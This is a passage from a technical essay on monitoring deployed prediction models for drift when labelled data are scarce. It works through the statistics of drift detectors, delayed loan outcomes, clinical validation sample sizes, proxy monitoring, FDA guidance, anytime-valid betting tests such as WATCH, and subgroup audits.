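| 150 | 150 | 10% and 17% | 0.09 |
| Previous 100 only | 100 | 10% and 20% | 0.048 |

ADWIN tries many splits, using a stricter limit to reduce false alarms, and it would not signal a change in these 300 cases. With ten times as many cases in the same proportions, all four p-values fall below 0.00001. The choice of window matters mainly when data are scarce if the change is sudden and lasting, but it matters at any sample size if the change is gradual or seasonal, because comparing this month with last month measures a different change from comparing it with last year.

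Gower-Winter and colleagues also measured accuracy on 11 real or semi-real streams. Random forests retrained at fixed intervals, with no drift detector, had median ranks of 3 and 4 among the methods tested. Simpler models with a detector had median ranks between 9 and 16. The researchers ask what purpose a detector serves if keeping data and retraining works as well.

That comparison is confounded by model strength, since forests are stronger than the single trees and naive Bayes classifiers used with most of the detectors. Comparisons within the same model are less one-sided. Averaged over the 11 streams, naive Bayes was 58% accurate without adaptation, 64% with DDM and 65% when reset at fixed intervals, so the detector did no better than fixed resets. A single decision tree scored 67% without adaptation, 70% with DDM and 65% with fixed resets. On the INSECTS stream with sudden changes,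 DDM and ADWIN raised the accuracy of both models by 6 to 10 points, while resetting every 60 cases barely changed the accuracy of naive Bayes and lowered the tree's by 15 points. A longer interval might have done better there, since the stream's segments last hundreds or thousands of cases.

Some of the apparent benefit of fast adaptation also comes from consecutive cases often sharing a label. On the forest cover stream, always predicting the previous label is 91% accurate. An adaptive forest was 89% accurate there when it learned from each label immediately, but only 70% when it had to wait for batches of labels. Lenders and clinics whose outcomes arrive late can't exploit this pattern, so they will see smaller gains than those measured with instant labels.

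At least part of the drift detection problem is well-posed. A model's owner can fix both comparison windows in advance and test whether the error rate in the last hundred labelled cases is higher than the rate measured at validation, even if nobody ever learns when the underlying process changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues themselves say that detection is not pointless, and they would like detectors to describe where and how the data changed. Retraining at fixed intervals is a poor substitute for detection where each new model needs approval, as a bank's scorecard does.

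### At a hundred labelled cases a month

Few small deployments have as much data as Oda's streams. At a hundred labelled cases a month, collecting the 10,000 cases before each change would take more than eight years. The two-axis monitor's delay of 500 to 1,650 cases would be 5 to 17 months, plus three more if outcomes take that long to arrive. DDM's delay of 21 to 660 cases would be at most seven months, but DDM raises frequent false alarms.

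A team can do better by using what it already knows. The default detectors estimate the normal error rate from the stream itself, which is why none of them raised an alarm after only 100 normal cases. If validation has already established that the normal rate is 10%, CUSUM can start from there. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods (2017)* gives its formula as

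g_i = max(0, g_{i−1} + x_i − δ)

with an alarm when g exceeds λ. Setting δ to 1/7, between the normal rate and the 20% that the owner wants to catch, means that each error adds 0.86 to the sum and each correct prediction subtracts 0.14. With λ = 5, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about 80 cases after a rise to 20%, and about 200 after a rise to 15%. False alarms come about once in 2,000 cases, or every 20 months. The baseline must be right, however. If the normal error rate is really 12%, false alarms come about every 600 cases.

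This detector would fail Oda's criterion badly, because it would raise a false alarm in almost every run of 10,000 normal cases. But a clinic that sees 1,200 cases a year could reasonably accept one unnecessary review every 20 months in return for catching a doubled error rate within about a month of the outcomes arriving.

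## Loans whose outcome is known a year later

The stream detectors receive each outcome soon after the prediction, but a lender has to wait. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a business approves 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% over the next 12 months. A year later, it can compare the number of defaults with the expected five. The researchers give two reasons why the count might be far from five: customers with the same attributes have become more or less risky, or the mix of customers has changed. Chance is a third possible reason, and with only 100 loans it can explain quite a large difference.

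### Five expected defaults

If each loan defaults independently with a probability of 5%, the number of defaults follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k defaults is

P(k) = C(100, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(100−k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans from 100. Exactly five defaults occur 18% of the time, and seven or more occur 23% of the time. To set an alarm, the lender adds up the probabilities of the highest counts. Nine or more defaults occur 6.3% of the time when nothing has changed, and ten or more occur 2.8% of the time. At the 5% level, the alarm must therefore start at ten.

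| True default rate | Alarm at 9 or more | Alarm at 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as forecast) | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| 7.5% | 34% | 22% |
| 10% | 68% | 55% |
| 15% | 97% | 94% |

Even after a year's wait, the test misses a doubling of the default rate almost half the time. A lender that loses more from bad loans than from an unnecessary review could reasonably lower the alarm threshold to nine.

A default count that matches the forecast is also weak evidence that the default rate hasn't changed. If five of 100 loans default, as forecast, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 1.6% to 11.3%, which includes twice the forecast rate.

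Defaults are also not fully independent, since a recession or factory closure affects many borrowers at once. If the default rate in ordinary years varies around 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, ten or more defaults will occur in about 6% of ordinary years, twice as often as the binomial test assumes.

### Accuracy and rare events

The same reasoning applies to a model's accuracy. Write p₀ for the old accuracy, which the owner knows from validation, and p₁ for the lower accuracy that the owner wants to detect. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of labelled cases needed is about

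n = ((1.645·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes about 250 cases. With 100 cases, the test raises an alarm at 16 or more errors and detects this fall only 43% of the time. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 70 cases, and detecting a fall to 88% takes almost 1,500. If the old accuracy comes from a validation sample the same size as the new one, detecting the fall to 85% takes about 540 cases in each sample.

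Accuracy is of little use to a lender, because a model that predicts no defaults is 95% accurate when 5% of borrowers default. Most of the information comes from the defaults. The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so the estimated default rate has a relative standard error of about 45% with five defaults and about 10% with 100. The 45% figure holds whether the five defaults come from 100 loans or from 10,000. The next table shows how many rows a test needs to detect a doubling of the event rate, again with a one-sided 5% level and 80% power.

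| Normal event rate | Rows needed | Events expected if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69 | 7 |
| 5% | 150 | 7 or 8 |
| 1% | 790 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 |

The number of rows rises more than a hundredfold, but the expected number of events hardly changes. (The formula is approximate, and an exact test needs slightly more of both.)

### How many events clinical researchers ask for

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a prediction model on new patients, a step called external validation. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* links the rule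 of 100 events and 100 non-events to 80% power. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice from Steyerberg, a specialist in such models, to collect more than 250 of each to detect small differences.

At a 5% default rate, 100 defaults require 2,000 loans. A lender that approves 100 loans a month would need 20 months to make that many loans and another year to learn the last outcomes.

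The AUC measures how well a model ranks risky cases above safe ones. If a scorecard has an AUC of 0.75 on 100 loans with five defaults, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.97. With the same AUC on 2,000 loans with 100 defaults, the interval narrows to 0.70 to 0.80. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) shows how to solve that formula directly for the required sample size, which earlier researchers had thought impossible.

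Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider the rules of thumb only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely a model's predictions vary. To show the problem with small samples, they took a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital, assumed its forecasts were exactly right, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, about 43 of whom deteriorated. For patients with a forecast risk of 90%, the estimated risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. A lender with five defaults has far less information than any of those studies.

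*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) applied Riley's method to the same covid-19 model and calculated a required sample of 1,056 patients, or about 450 events. Estimating the calibration slope, which measures whether high forecasts are too high and low ones too low, required this many. Estimating the ratio of observed to expected events required only 425 patients, and estimating the AUC required 359.

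These targets are stricter than an alarm needs because they are meant for validation studies, which measure performance precisely. An alarm only has to distinguish a 5% default rate from a 10% one, which takes about 150 loans. A small lender can therefore run the alarm, but the same loans are too few to show that its scorecard still ranks borrowers as well as it did.

### What happens during the wait

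Label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning its outcome. Solozobov (2026) calls it the blind period in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. Card fraud usually comes to light within days or weeks, when customers report charges they did not make, but in insurance the delay can last years.

Suppose default risk doubles for all loans granted from January onwards. The lender learns the full outcome of January's 100 loans the following January, and the test then has a 55% chance of raising an alarm. A month later, it can pool two months' loans and raise an alarm if 16 or more of the 200 defaulted, which detects the doubling 86% of the time. By then, the lender has granted 1,400 loans at the higher risk and can expect about 70 more defaults than it planned for.

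Including newer loans in the count makes the model look better than it is. A six-month-old loan has had only half as long to default as a year-old one, so the sample will have too few defaults. The lender should count only loans that have reached a full year, or compare loans of the same age.

Tracking an outcome that is earlier and more common than default can help. Suppose 20% of borrowers normally miss at least one payment in their first three months, and the trouble that doubles defaults raises this to 30%. An alarm at 28 or more such borrowers in 100 gives a false alarm 3.4% of the time and detects the rise 70% of the time. This is better than the test on defaults and gives a result nine months sooner. But it works only if early missed payments keep the same relation to later defaults. A change in the payment date, for example, could increase missed payments without making anyone more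 likely to default.

### Outcomes for approved applicants only

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a scorecard on approved loans overestimates its performance, because the lender approved the applicants it considered least risky.

A change in approval policy can also hide drift. Suppose half of the approved borrowers belong to a group that defaults at 2% and half to a group that defaults at 8%, for an overall rate of 5%. The rates then rise to 3% and 12%, while the lender becomes stricter and takes only a quarter of its borrowers from the riskier group. The overall default rate is now 5.25%, almost the same as before, although both groups default 50% more often. The model's forecast for the same loans is 3.5%, so given enough loans, the lender would detect the change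 by comparing defaults with that forecast. It should therefore test against the current forecast and not last year's default rate.

The lender cannot make this comparison for rejected applicants. If they have become safer, it will keep rejecting good customers and will be unable to tell from its records.

Whether statistics can correct for this depends on how the lender made its decisions. If it used only the recorded features, approved and rejected applicants with the same features should have the same risk, so approved borrowers can stand in for rejected ones wherever the two groups overlap. This no longer holds if staff also used information that is not in the table. For example, Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants with good scores whom staff reject by hand because of a court judgment.

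Their own method for evaluating a scorecard gives each rejected applicant an assumed probability of default, draws outcomes at random many times, and measures performance on approved and rejected applicants together. In their experiments on microloans, using this method to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. Retraining the scorecard on guessed outcomes for rejected applicants helped only modestly. The evaluation method is less suited to detecting drift, because the assumed probabilities come from past experience and drift may have made them wrong.

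The direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random. Kozodoi and colleagues had a sample of such loans, which is rare in this field, and used it to check their results. Random approval is expensive, however. If rejected applicants default at 20%, approving 100 of them leads to about 20 defaults and narrows the estimate of their default rate only to between about 13% and 29%.

Monitors can also lack outcomes because someone acted on the prediction, as Naveed and colleagues note. If a hospital treats a patient because of the model's warning and the patient recovers, the correct warning looks like a mistake in the records.

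### Monitoring with proxies

Proxy monitoring uses quantities that are available before outcomes and should change when a model gets worse. Solozobov lists seven kinds and rates how well each would detect concept drift. The ratings are Solozobov's judgement, not measurements.

| Proxy | Rating for concept drift | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's scores | None | Yes |
| Distribution of the features | None | Yes |
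| The model's uncertainty | Weak | Yes |
| Disagreement between models | Moderate | No |
| Manual reviews, complaints and overrides | Moderate | No |
| Early outcomes | Moderate | No |
| Approximate outcomes from other sources, such as card-network alerts | Moderate | No |

The "moderate" rating for disagreement is too high. If all the models were trained on old data, their disagreement depends only on the features, as in the label-free tests of harm on the heart disease patients, so pure concept drift cannot change it. Disagreement can reveal concept drift only if one of the models was trained on newer outcomes.

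Monitoring a model's uncertainty has a similar problem. One popular method estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a scorecard gives each of 100 borrowers a 5% risk of default and predicts that all of them will repay, the method estimates an accuracy of 95%. If the true default rate doubles to 10% while the features stay the same, the estimate remains 95%, but the actual accuracy falls to 90%.

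Solozobov combines the proxies into a single score between 0 and 1 for how well the available evidence supports continued use of the model:

S = A · (0.2·C + 0.3·F + 0.3·R + 0.2·P)

C is the share of decisions with a known outcome. F measures how recent the known outcomes are and falls to 0.55 after 30 days and to 0.05 after 150. R is the model's reliability, and P measures how closely the current data resemble the reference data. A is 1 in normal conditions and shrinks when C or R is too low. Solozobov considers the evidence insufficient below 0.5. When outcomes are missing, the monitor estimates R and P from the proxies.

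Solozobov tested this on 590,540 online card transactions from a public fraud dataset, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and used the remaining five 30-day windows as new data. One scenario added random noise to three features. A second combined noise with changed outcomes. A third left the features unchanged and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, which cut the fraud rate to 0.2% by the last window. The table gives the scores in the last window.

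| Scenario | Score from proxies | Score from actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No added drift | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Noise in the features | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Noise and changed outcomes | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Changed outcomes only | 0.294 | 0.008 |

Solozobov counted a scenario as detected if the proxy score was more than 0.05 below its value without added drift. By this measure, the monitor detected the two noise scenarios in all five windows and the third scenario in none.

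The 100% detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because a real lender cannot compare its data with an unaltered copy of the same month. The experiment also produced no false-alarm rate, because the unaltered data served as the baseline. The windows averaged about 91,000 transactions, so the results are little evidence of how well monitoring works with a hundred.

The noise was also unusually easy to detect. Solozobov reports a population stability index of 12.9 to 15.1 for the features, against an alarm threshold of 0.25. The noise in the first window was only 0.3 standard deviations, which would give an index of about 0.004 in a normally distributed column. The most likely explanation is that at least one column has few distinct values, so the noise moved cases into bins that had been empty.

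The score also falls without drift, because half of its weight is on C and F, which decline as the wait for outcomes goes on. With no added drift, it dropped below 0.5 in the fourth window. Solozobov argues that this is correct because evidence weakens with age, but it means that an owner cannot tell from a low score whether the model has got worse or the outcomes are late.

The follow-up study on Lending Club loans confirmed that the monitors cannot detect changed outcomes. It also has a result from real data that is more directly relevant to lenders. Solozobov kept the 2008 model fixed and added no artificial drift. The combined alarm had reached "critical" by 2011 and stayed there through 2018. After 2012 it could rise no further, so it could not have shown any new problem.

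The proxies did not follow the defaults closely either. The stability index for the model's scores peaked at 1.03 in 2013, when 16% of loans defaulted, and was 0.82 in 2017, when 27% did. A higher default rate does not by itself mean worse forecasts, and Solozobov does not report the model's accuracy by year, so the study cannot show whether the alarms were right. The data include only approved loans.

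Solozobov tentatively suggests checking true outcomes at intervals shorter than about 30 days instead of waiting for all of them. That could work for fraud, where an investigator can look into a sample of transactions, but a lender cannot find out in 30 days whether a loan will default within a year.

A proxy alarm is a reason to investigate, but it cannot show that the model has become less accurate. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks the whole population's credit records for marketing. Everyone gains a credit enquiry, and a scorecard that counts enquiries as a sign of risk will rate everyone as riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. A feature monitor would raise an alarm, but finding the cause would take someone who knows the market.

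### Why monitoring relies on feature drift

In the review by Naveed and colleagues, feature drift is among the most frequently monitored properties, along with operational measures such as speed and errors. Only two of the 94 sources cover concept drift, the least monitored property.

That count somewhat overstates the neglect. Of the 94 sources, 38 deal only with generative AI, where there is often no single outcome to compare with a prediction. The review also counts predictive performance as a separate property, and many sources monitor it. A lender that compares its forecasts with actual defaults will notice harmful concept drift, even if it doesn't use that term.

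Practitioners rely on feature drift mainly because the data are available. Features arrive with every application, the reference sample is already on file, and software can run the same tests on any table. Outcomes arrive late or not at all, and 15 of the sources name this as a problem. Eight offer some way of dealing with it, mostly through proxies. Naveed and colleagues conclude that current monitoring is better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

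They recommend checking proxies against outcomes once the outcomes arrive, including for cases that raised no alarm, since only those can reveal what the proxy missed. A lender can do this by storing each month's proxy readings and later adding the number of defaults among that month's loans. After two years the lender has only 12 months of loans with full outcomes, and the correlation between proxy and defaults must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. With 100 loans a month, chance alone moves the monthly count by about two defaults either way, so even a good proxy may not reach that correlation.

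## A testing plan for clinical models

A hospital often learns an outcome sooner than a lender does, because a laboratory result or a readmission can show within weeks whether a prediction was right. The hospital can therefore monitor the model's performance directly. Dolin and colleagues argue that every clinical model should have such monitoring, and that planned hypothesis tests should replace the occasional manual checks they see in practice. They cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review examined gaps in what makers report, so the figure may miss unpublished plans.

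### The hypotheses

The proposal has one group of tests for changes in the data and another for a fall in performance. In the table, X covers both the model's inputs and clinical variables that the model does not use, and Z records whether each prediction was correct.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Suggested tests |
|---|---|---|
| Have the patients changed? | P(X) is the same | Means: z, t, Mann–Whitney. Spread: F, Bartlett, Levene. Whole distribution: Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Anderson–Darling, Friedman–Rafsky, MMD |
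| Has the outcome become more or less common? | P(Y) is the same | The same tests |
| Has the relation between features and outcome changed? | P(X, Y) is the same | The same tests |
| Has performance fallen too far? | The fall is at most τ | One-sided test of old against new performance |
| Is performance below a required minimum? | Performance is at or above the minimum | One-sided test against a fixed value |
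| Do the errors now affect different patients? | P(X, Z) is the same | The whole-distribution tests |

Only the tests on P(X) work without outcome data. One of them, the Friedman–Rafsky test, links each row to similar rows and counts the links between old and new rows. The earlier comparisons did not include this test.

The margin τ is the tolerated fall in performance described earlier, and clinicians choose it before seeing the new data. With M₀ for performance at validation and M₁ for performance now, the main test is

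H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

With a margin, a trivial fall no longer triggers an alarm in a very large sample. The test as Dolin and colleagues set it up can't demonstrate sustained performance, although they write that it is useful for this. A small sample will usually fail to reject H₀ whatever the model's performance. To show that performance has held up, the clinic must swap the hypotheses, so that rejecting the null rules out a fall of τ or more. Suppose a model was 90% accurate at validation and still is, and the margin is five points. With 100 cases, the clinic can rule out an accuracy of 85% only if it finds eight errors or fewer, which happens 32% of the time. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs about 280 cases.

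The scheme runs the performance test only if a test on the data has found a significant change, which can also make a harmful shift harder to detect. If the data test detects such a shift 40% of the time and the performance test detects it 50% of the time, the two in sequence detect it at most 40% of the time, and only 20% if their results are independent. A clinic with a hundred cases should run the performance test whatever the data test finds.

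Their procedure can also mistake concept drift for label shift, because it tests the joint distribution for concept drift only if a first test finds no change in P(Y). In the lender's concept-drift example, the default rate rose from 6% to 11%, so the procedure would classify it as label shift. For unclear cases, they suggest a better check, comparing the features of patients who had the same outcome. Label shift leaves the distribution of those features unchanged, but the check needs enough patients with each outcome.

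### What the FDA has asked for

The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, advises manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing AI in health care. The draft is labeled "nonbinding" and "not for implementation". Manufacturers may include the plan in their marketing application, as FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) notes, but the draft does not require them to.

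Later in 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how hospitals and makers detect drift and what should trigger a closer look. The request is neither draft nor final guidance. The January draft was still not final in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA had placed it on its second-tier list the year before.

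The most practical step so far is a contract with ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, announced it in November 2026 and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). None of these steps requires makers in general to run statistical tests on deployed models, though makers must still report serious injuries and malfunctions, as they do for other devices.

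### Why weekly checks break a fixed-sample test

A test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. As with daily column tests, repeating it raises that chance, and running it on each week's new patients gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Adding each week's patients to a growing sample and testing all of them together still leaves a high risk of false alarms. Successive results are strongly correlated, but the difference between old and new data, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating, and each test is another chance for it to go beyond 1.96. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 32% after 52 weekly tests and approaches 100% if the clinic keeps testing indefinitely.

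Oda reports that in borderline cases, where the change is about as large as the monitor's threshold, repeated testing reached a verdict in 63% of runs. Those verdicts split almost evenly between the two possible actions, so a clinic that acted on one would in effect be choosing at random.

### Betting on the model's errors

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee no matter how often someone checks the data. One way to build such a test is to imagine a bettor who wagers that the model has got worse.

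Suppose the model was wrong about 10% of patients at validation, and the bettor thinks that it is now wrong about 20%. The bettor starts with a stake of 1. After each error, the money multiplies by 0.20/0.10 = 2. After each correct prediction, it multiplies by 0.80/0.90 = 0.889. If the error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1

so the game is fair. The next table shows the bettor's money when errors come at regular intervals.

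| Labelled cases | Every fifth prediction wrong | Every tenth prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 0.16 |
| 70 | 22.4 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 84.8 | 0.03 |

The clinic raises an alarm if the money ever reaches 20 times the original stake. In a fair game, the chance of this is at most 1/20, or 5%, no matter how long the game lasts. If more than one bettor in 20 could reach that amount and stop there, the average payout would exceed the original stake, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets the clinic check the money after every patient and keep the 5% limit.

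Because of this guarantee, the bet is less sensitive than a single fixed test at exactly 100 cases. The money is at 20 or more only if there have been at least 19 errors, while the fixed test raises an alarm at 16. But the bet can raise an alarm earlier, and if the error rate doubles on the first day, it takes about 75 cases on average to detect the change.

A long normal period before the change makes detection much slower. After 100 normal cases, the bettor has about 0.03 left and needs about 155 more cases to reach 20. After a normal year of 1,200 cases, it would need more than a thousand. Resetting the bettor's money to 1 whenever it falls below 1 fixes this, but replaces the lifetime guarantee with a limit on how often false alarms occur on average. The CUSUM detector suggested earlier for a hundred labelled cases a month is almost exactly this bet on a logarithmic scale, with its alarm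 at about 58.

Oda's summary figure for a betting version of the two-axis monitor is a detection delay 20% longer than with repeated testing, but on clear-cut drifts the delay was 1.8 to 2.6 times as long. The betting version raised no false alarms on the streams without drift. Oda notes that the guarantee covers only the time up to the first alarm. A clinic that resets the monitor after each alarm must divide its 5% false alarm allowance among the restarts to keep a lifetime limit.

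### WATCH: mild and harmful shift

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of bet but is designed to avoid alarms when the mix of patients changes harmlessly. The monitor ranks each new patient's prediction error among the errors for a set of calibration patients whose outcomes are known. The p-value is roughly the share of calibration errors that are larger. If 3 of 99 calibration patients had a larger error than the new patient, the p-value is between 0.03 and 0.04.

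If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a bettor cannot expect to profit by betting on whether the next one will be low. A bet on low values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which is about 1.47 for p = 0.035 and 0.6 for p = 0.9. The monitor splits the money among bets on low values, bets on high values and no bet, and adjusts the split as results arrive. Prinster and colleagues call the running total a conformal test martingale. "Conformal" refers to the ranking against calibration cases, and a martingale is a gambler's running total in a fair game.

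This basic version reacts to any change that affects the errors, including a harmless one. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients are under 65, 20 are older, and the model is less accurate for the older ones. If the clinic begins to see as many older patients as younger ones, larger errors become more common even though the model is no worse for either group. WATCH corrects for this by weighting each calibration patient by the current share of such patients divided by their share in the calibration data. Here each older patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

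Suppose 2 younger and 10 older calibration patients had larger errors than a new older patient. Without weights, the p-value is about 0.12, which makes the new patient's error look unusual. With weights, it is about 0.27, much closer to the proportion of older patients with a larger error, which is one half. If the weights are right and P(Y|X) has not changed, the weighted p-values are again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bettor stops winning.

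A second martingale uses only the features. It starts the reweighting when it has grown enough, and helps to explain an alarm afterwards.

| Feature monitor | Weighted error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | No alarm | Mild covariate shift; the weights have absorbed it |
| High | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct by weighting |
| Low | Alarm | Concept drift |

The extreme case arises when new patients resemble nobody in the calibration set, since no weighting can then supply the missing evidence.

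In a test on US medical spending data, a harmless covariate shift began after the 500th of 3,000 cases. Averaged over 200 runs, the unweighted version raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. Both versions took an average of 115 to 192 cases to detect harmful concept drift across three tabular datasets, with the lifetime false-alarm probability set at 1%. An older betting method that tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the true value took 475 to 813.

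At a hundred labelled patients a month, 115 to 192 cases would take one to two months to collect, plus the wait for outcomes. But the delay depends on the size of the drift. Oda's re-implementation of WATCH detected the drastic rule changes in the STAGGER stream within 34 to 51 cases. It missed the subtler threshold change in three of five SEA streams and took 821 and 5,506 cases to detect it in the other two. It also raised false alarms on two of five streams without drift at every threshold tried. Oda blames unstable weights and notes that these results may not match the original software.

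Such false alarms do not contradict the theory. The null hypothesis includes the assumption that the estimated weights are correct, so an inaccurate weight can trigger an alarm when no harm has occurred. WATCH estimates the weights by training a classifier to separate old patients from new, and a hundred new rows are very few for that. Prinster and colleagues have also corrected the theory. Earlier versions left out the condition that, given the set of past cases, their order must not influence the next one. The covariate-shift setting above meets this condition.

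Dolin and colleagues reject conformal monitors in favour of two-sample tests. They argue that such monitors do not distinguish covariate shift from concept drift, though WATCH does so at least partly. They also object that the monitors assume cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and they are right that this assumption often fails in hospitals. But their own tests assume that cases within each period are independent, which fails for the same reasons.

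### Ten patients in a subgroup

An average can hide harm to a small group. If 10% of a clinic's patients belong to a subgroup, a month with 100 patients will include about 10 of them, and 94% of such months will include between 5 and 15.

Suppose the model's error rate triples from 10% to 30% in that subgroup and doesn't change for other patients. The overall error rate rises only from 10% to 12%, and a test on all 100 patients detects this about 14% of the time. A test on the ten subgroup patients needs a threshold of four errors to keep its false-alarm rate below 5%, and it detects the tripling 35% of the time. Collecting the 70 or so cases needed to detect a doubling with 80% power would take seven months. Testing ten such subgroups each month would also multiply false alarms, as testing many columns does.

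Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, propose a method called SHIFT that searches for the affected subgroup. The user sets the smallest subgroup of interest, such as 5% of patients, and the smallest fall in performance that matters. The method then works in two stages:

1. It asks whether any subgroup of that size has suffered such a fall, with separate tests for falls due to covariate shift and falls due to concept drift. Like a domain classifier, it splits the data, using one part to find the most suspicious subgroup and the rest to test it.
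2. If it finds one, it asks whether a change in one column, or a few, could explain the fall. It flags every column whose explanation the data do not reject.

In simulated data with ten columns, SHIFT detected concept drift in a small subgroup 56% of the time and covariate shift in a subgroup 94% of the time. A kernel test of conditional independence detected them 26% and 0% of the time, respectively, and MMD 6% and 46%. These figures come from only 25 simulated datasets, so the 56% could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. Each dataset had 2,000 cases from before the change and 2,000 from after. In the concept-drift simulation, the subgroup made up 7.8% of the cases, or about 156 of the 2,000 new ones, and overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

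Singh and colleagues tested SHIFT on real hospital records. They took a model trained at an academic hospital to predict readmission of heart-failure patients and applied it at a hospital that serves patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this column from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant.

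Singh and colleagues advise having at least 100 cases in the smallest subgroup of interest. That takes 1,000 patients, or ten months at the clinic, for a 10% subgroup, and 20 months for a 5% subgroup. The second stage is also weak with few cases. It flags every column that its test fails to reject, and tests on small samples rarely reject anything, so a small clinic would probably see most of its columns flagged. SHIFT looks better suited to a yearly audit, or to a group of hospitals that pool their records.

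A clinic can name two or three subgroups in advance and ask a clinician to read every wrong prediction in them. With ten patients a month and a 10% error rate, the clinician would read about one case a month.

### A plan for 100 patients a month

Suppose a model predicts whether a clinic's patients have a condition that affects about 40% of them, and a laboratory test shows whether each prediction was right a month later. The model was right for 90% of 2,000 validation patients, so the uncertainty in that baseline is small.

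The clinicians first choose the margin, here five points, which means tolerating an accuracy of 85%. They then choose the lower accuracy that the monitor must detect, here 80%. The two accuracies have to differ because no test can reliably distinguish an accuracy just inside the margin from one just outside it. The formula used earlier for accuracy, with the tolerated accuracy in place of the old one, gives the sample size for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

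| Margin | Lowest tolerated accuracy | Cases needed to detect a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 69 |
| 2 points | 88% | 119 |
| 5 points | 85% | 342 |
| 8 points | 82% | About 2,350 |

With a margin of five points, the clinic needs 342 cases, so it must pool four months of patients. The table below gives the exact alarm rule for each pooling window.

| Months pooled | Alarm at | False alarms if accuracy is 85% | Power if accuracy is 80% | Power if accuracy is 75% |
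|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 errors in 100 | 3.9% | 35% | 79% |
| 2 | 39 in 200 | 5.0% | 60% | 97% |
| 3 | 56 in 300 | 4.8% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 4 | 73 in 400 | 4.3% | 83% | Over 99% |

If accuracy drops to 80% on 1 January, the clinic will have four full months of affected patients by the end of April and the last of their results by the end of May. It then has an 83% chance of an alarm. By that time the model has assessed about 500 patients at the lower accuracy and made about 50 more errors than it would have at 90%. The clinic could get an alarm earlier by testing the latest four months every month instead of waiting for a separate block. The chance of an alarm is about 4% once the window includes two affected months and 37% once it includes three.

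The clinic should also run a one-month window alongside the four-month one to catch a collapse in accuracy. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at each check below 5%, it can raise the limits to 23 errors in one month and 75 in four. The one-month test's power to detect a fall to 75% accuracy then drops from 79% to 71%, and the four-month test's power to detect a fall to 80% accuracy drops from 83% to 75%.

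Repeating the test every month is much less of a problem with the margin than it was before. The 5% limit on false alarms applies when accuracy is exactly 85%. If accuracy is still 90%, 100 cases will contain 22 or more errors about once in 3,000 months, and the chance of 73 or more errors in 400 cases is below one in a million. Repeated checks add many false alarms only if the model has already lost most of the margin, and a review is still useful then.

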